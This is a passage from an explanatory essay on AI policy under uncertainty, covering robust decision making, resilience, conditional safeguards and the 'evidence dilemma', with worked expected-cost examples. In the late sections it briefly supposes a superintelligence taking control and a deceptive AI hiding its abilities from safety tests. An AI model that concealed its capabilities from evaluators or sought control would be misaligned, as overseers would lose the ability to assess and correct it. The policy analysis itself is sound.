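A single figure for the harm done by limits is also too simple, because people would lose the most benefits in the futures where AI is most powerful. If AI will never cure much, delaying it for a year does little harm, but if Amodei is right about medicine, the same delay would lead to many deaths. Limits may also do political harm. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) describes Cowen as arguing that people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power because of a risk that was far from certain. A government might keep such powers long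 after the danger had passed.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) suggests why well-informed people fill in the table so differently. She suspects that many of those who don't worry much expect human-level AI soon, but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. She asks people to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop things like batteries, materials and robots. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. Someone who answers "two" has much less reason to accept the drawbacks of limits on AI than someone who answers "fifty", even if they agree on when such AI will arrive.

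### Plans that hold up in many futures

Planners use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which people can't agree on how events work, how likely the outcomes are or how much each outcome matters. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for such cases called robust decision making. Planners usually try to predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. Lempert's method starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail:

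1. List the possible plans, the goals and everything important that people are unsure about.
2. Use a computer model to see how each plan does under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Look for what the failures have in common.
4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

Lempert and colleagues applied this to a water agency in southern California. They found that its long-term plan did badly mainly if three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency didn't need to agree on how likely this combination was before considering saving more water, watching for the danger signs and adding further measures if they appeared.

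An analyst applying the same method to AI would start with the plan of not preparing and ask when that plan would be a mistake. In the decision table, not preparing is a mistake if the probability of a fast transition is above 6.25 percent. Cowen and Alexander could agree on that threshold while disagreeing about whether the real probability is higher. But nobody has a model of superintelligence comparable to the well-tested models of rivers and rainfall that water planners use. The method also covers only the futures that somebody thought to include.

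In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for a similar policy on different grounds. They expect AI's transformative effects on the economy and society to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*). Because they know that others disagree, they look for policies that would help either way, and they settle on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting by companies, whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government, and help for defenders, such as software maintainers, to use AI.

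Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or governments. That policy might help if the main danger is terrorists or criminals getting hold of it. But they argue that it would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on a few systems and on controls that might fail. A measure designed for one scenario can therefore do harm in another, so people can't simply adopt every suggested precaution.

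Another advantage of resilience is that we can build it without first settling the argument about self-improving AI. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better off whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate about AI safety should centre on that question.

But resilience, such as the ability to repair a power grid after an attack, only helps if people survive to recover, and a superintelligence determined to take control might defeat every defence. Resilience therefore works well in many scenarios, but not in those that Mowshowitz fears most. Anyone who relies on it alone is assuming that those scenarios are unlikely enough to neglect, so even this policy depends on a rough judgement of probability.

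### Waiting for evidence

Another way to deal with costly measures is to agree on them now and apply them only if certain evidence appears. AI companies have tried this. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy of adopting stricter safeguards when its models reached certain levels of ability. In May 2025 it applied one set of these safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4. Tests hadn't established that the model could seriously help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but the company could no longer rule this out. A rule that applies when developers can't show that a model is safe takes effect earlier than one that applies only after somebody has shown that it is dangerous.

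Measures of this kind should appeal to an ordinary agnostic, who expects to learn more, but someone who thinks the future is unknowable in principle couldn't say what evidence to wait for. Writing the conditions down in advance also makes it harder for people to keep naming new signs to wait for, as Aaronson complains they do.

The obvious objection is that the evidence may come too late. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to harm. The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) raises the same objection in its title and argues for slowing AI down.

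How much this matters depends on how often a warning would arrive in time. Take the case in which limits cost 50 and reduce the damage from 1,000 to 200, and suppose that a fast transition has a probability of 10 percent. The expected cost is 100 if the government never imposes limits and 70 if it imposes them at once. Now suppose it waits for a warning sign, which has a 5 percent chance of being a false alarm if no transition is coming:

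- If a warning comes in time before 80 percent of fast transitions, the expected cost of waiting is about 42, which is much better than acting at once.
- If a warning comes in time before only 40 percent of them, the expected cost is about 72, which is slightly worse than acting at once.

The break-even point is about 43 percent. Nobody knows the real figure, but there are reasons to fear it is low. A deceptive AI might hide the abilities people are testing for. Governments are also slow compared with AI. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold while a government takes 18 months to pass a law in response to a warning sign. To be in time, the government would have to act on abilities far below the level that worries it, or pass the law beforehand so that it can apply the limits within days.

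Sceptics have to make these choices too. Since their arguments aren't conclusive, Williams thinks the possibility that they are wrong "should weigh heavily on collective decision making". Someone who is 90 percent sure that no fast transition is coming still gives it a 10 percent chance and, with the numbers in the decision table, should accept a loss of 5 to prepare. They can consistently refuse to accept a loss of 50 to limit AI development, but only if they also have good reason to think that a bad transition wouldn't be ten times as damaging as the table assumes.
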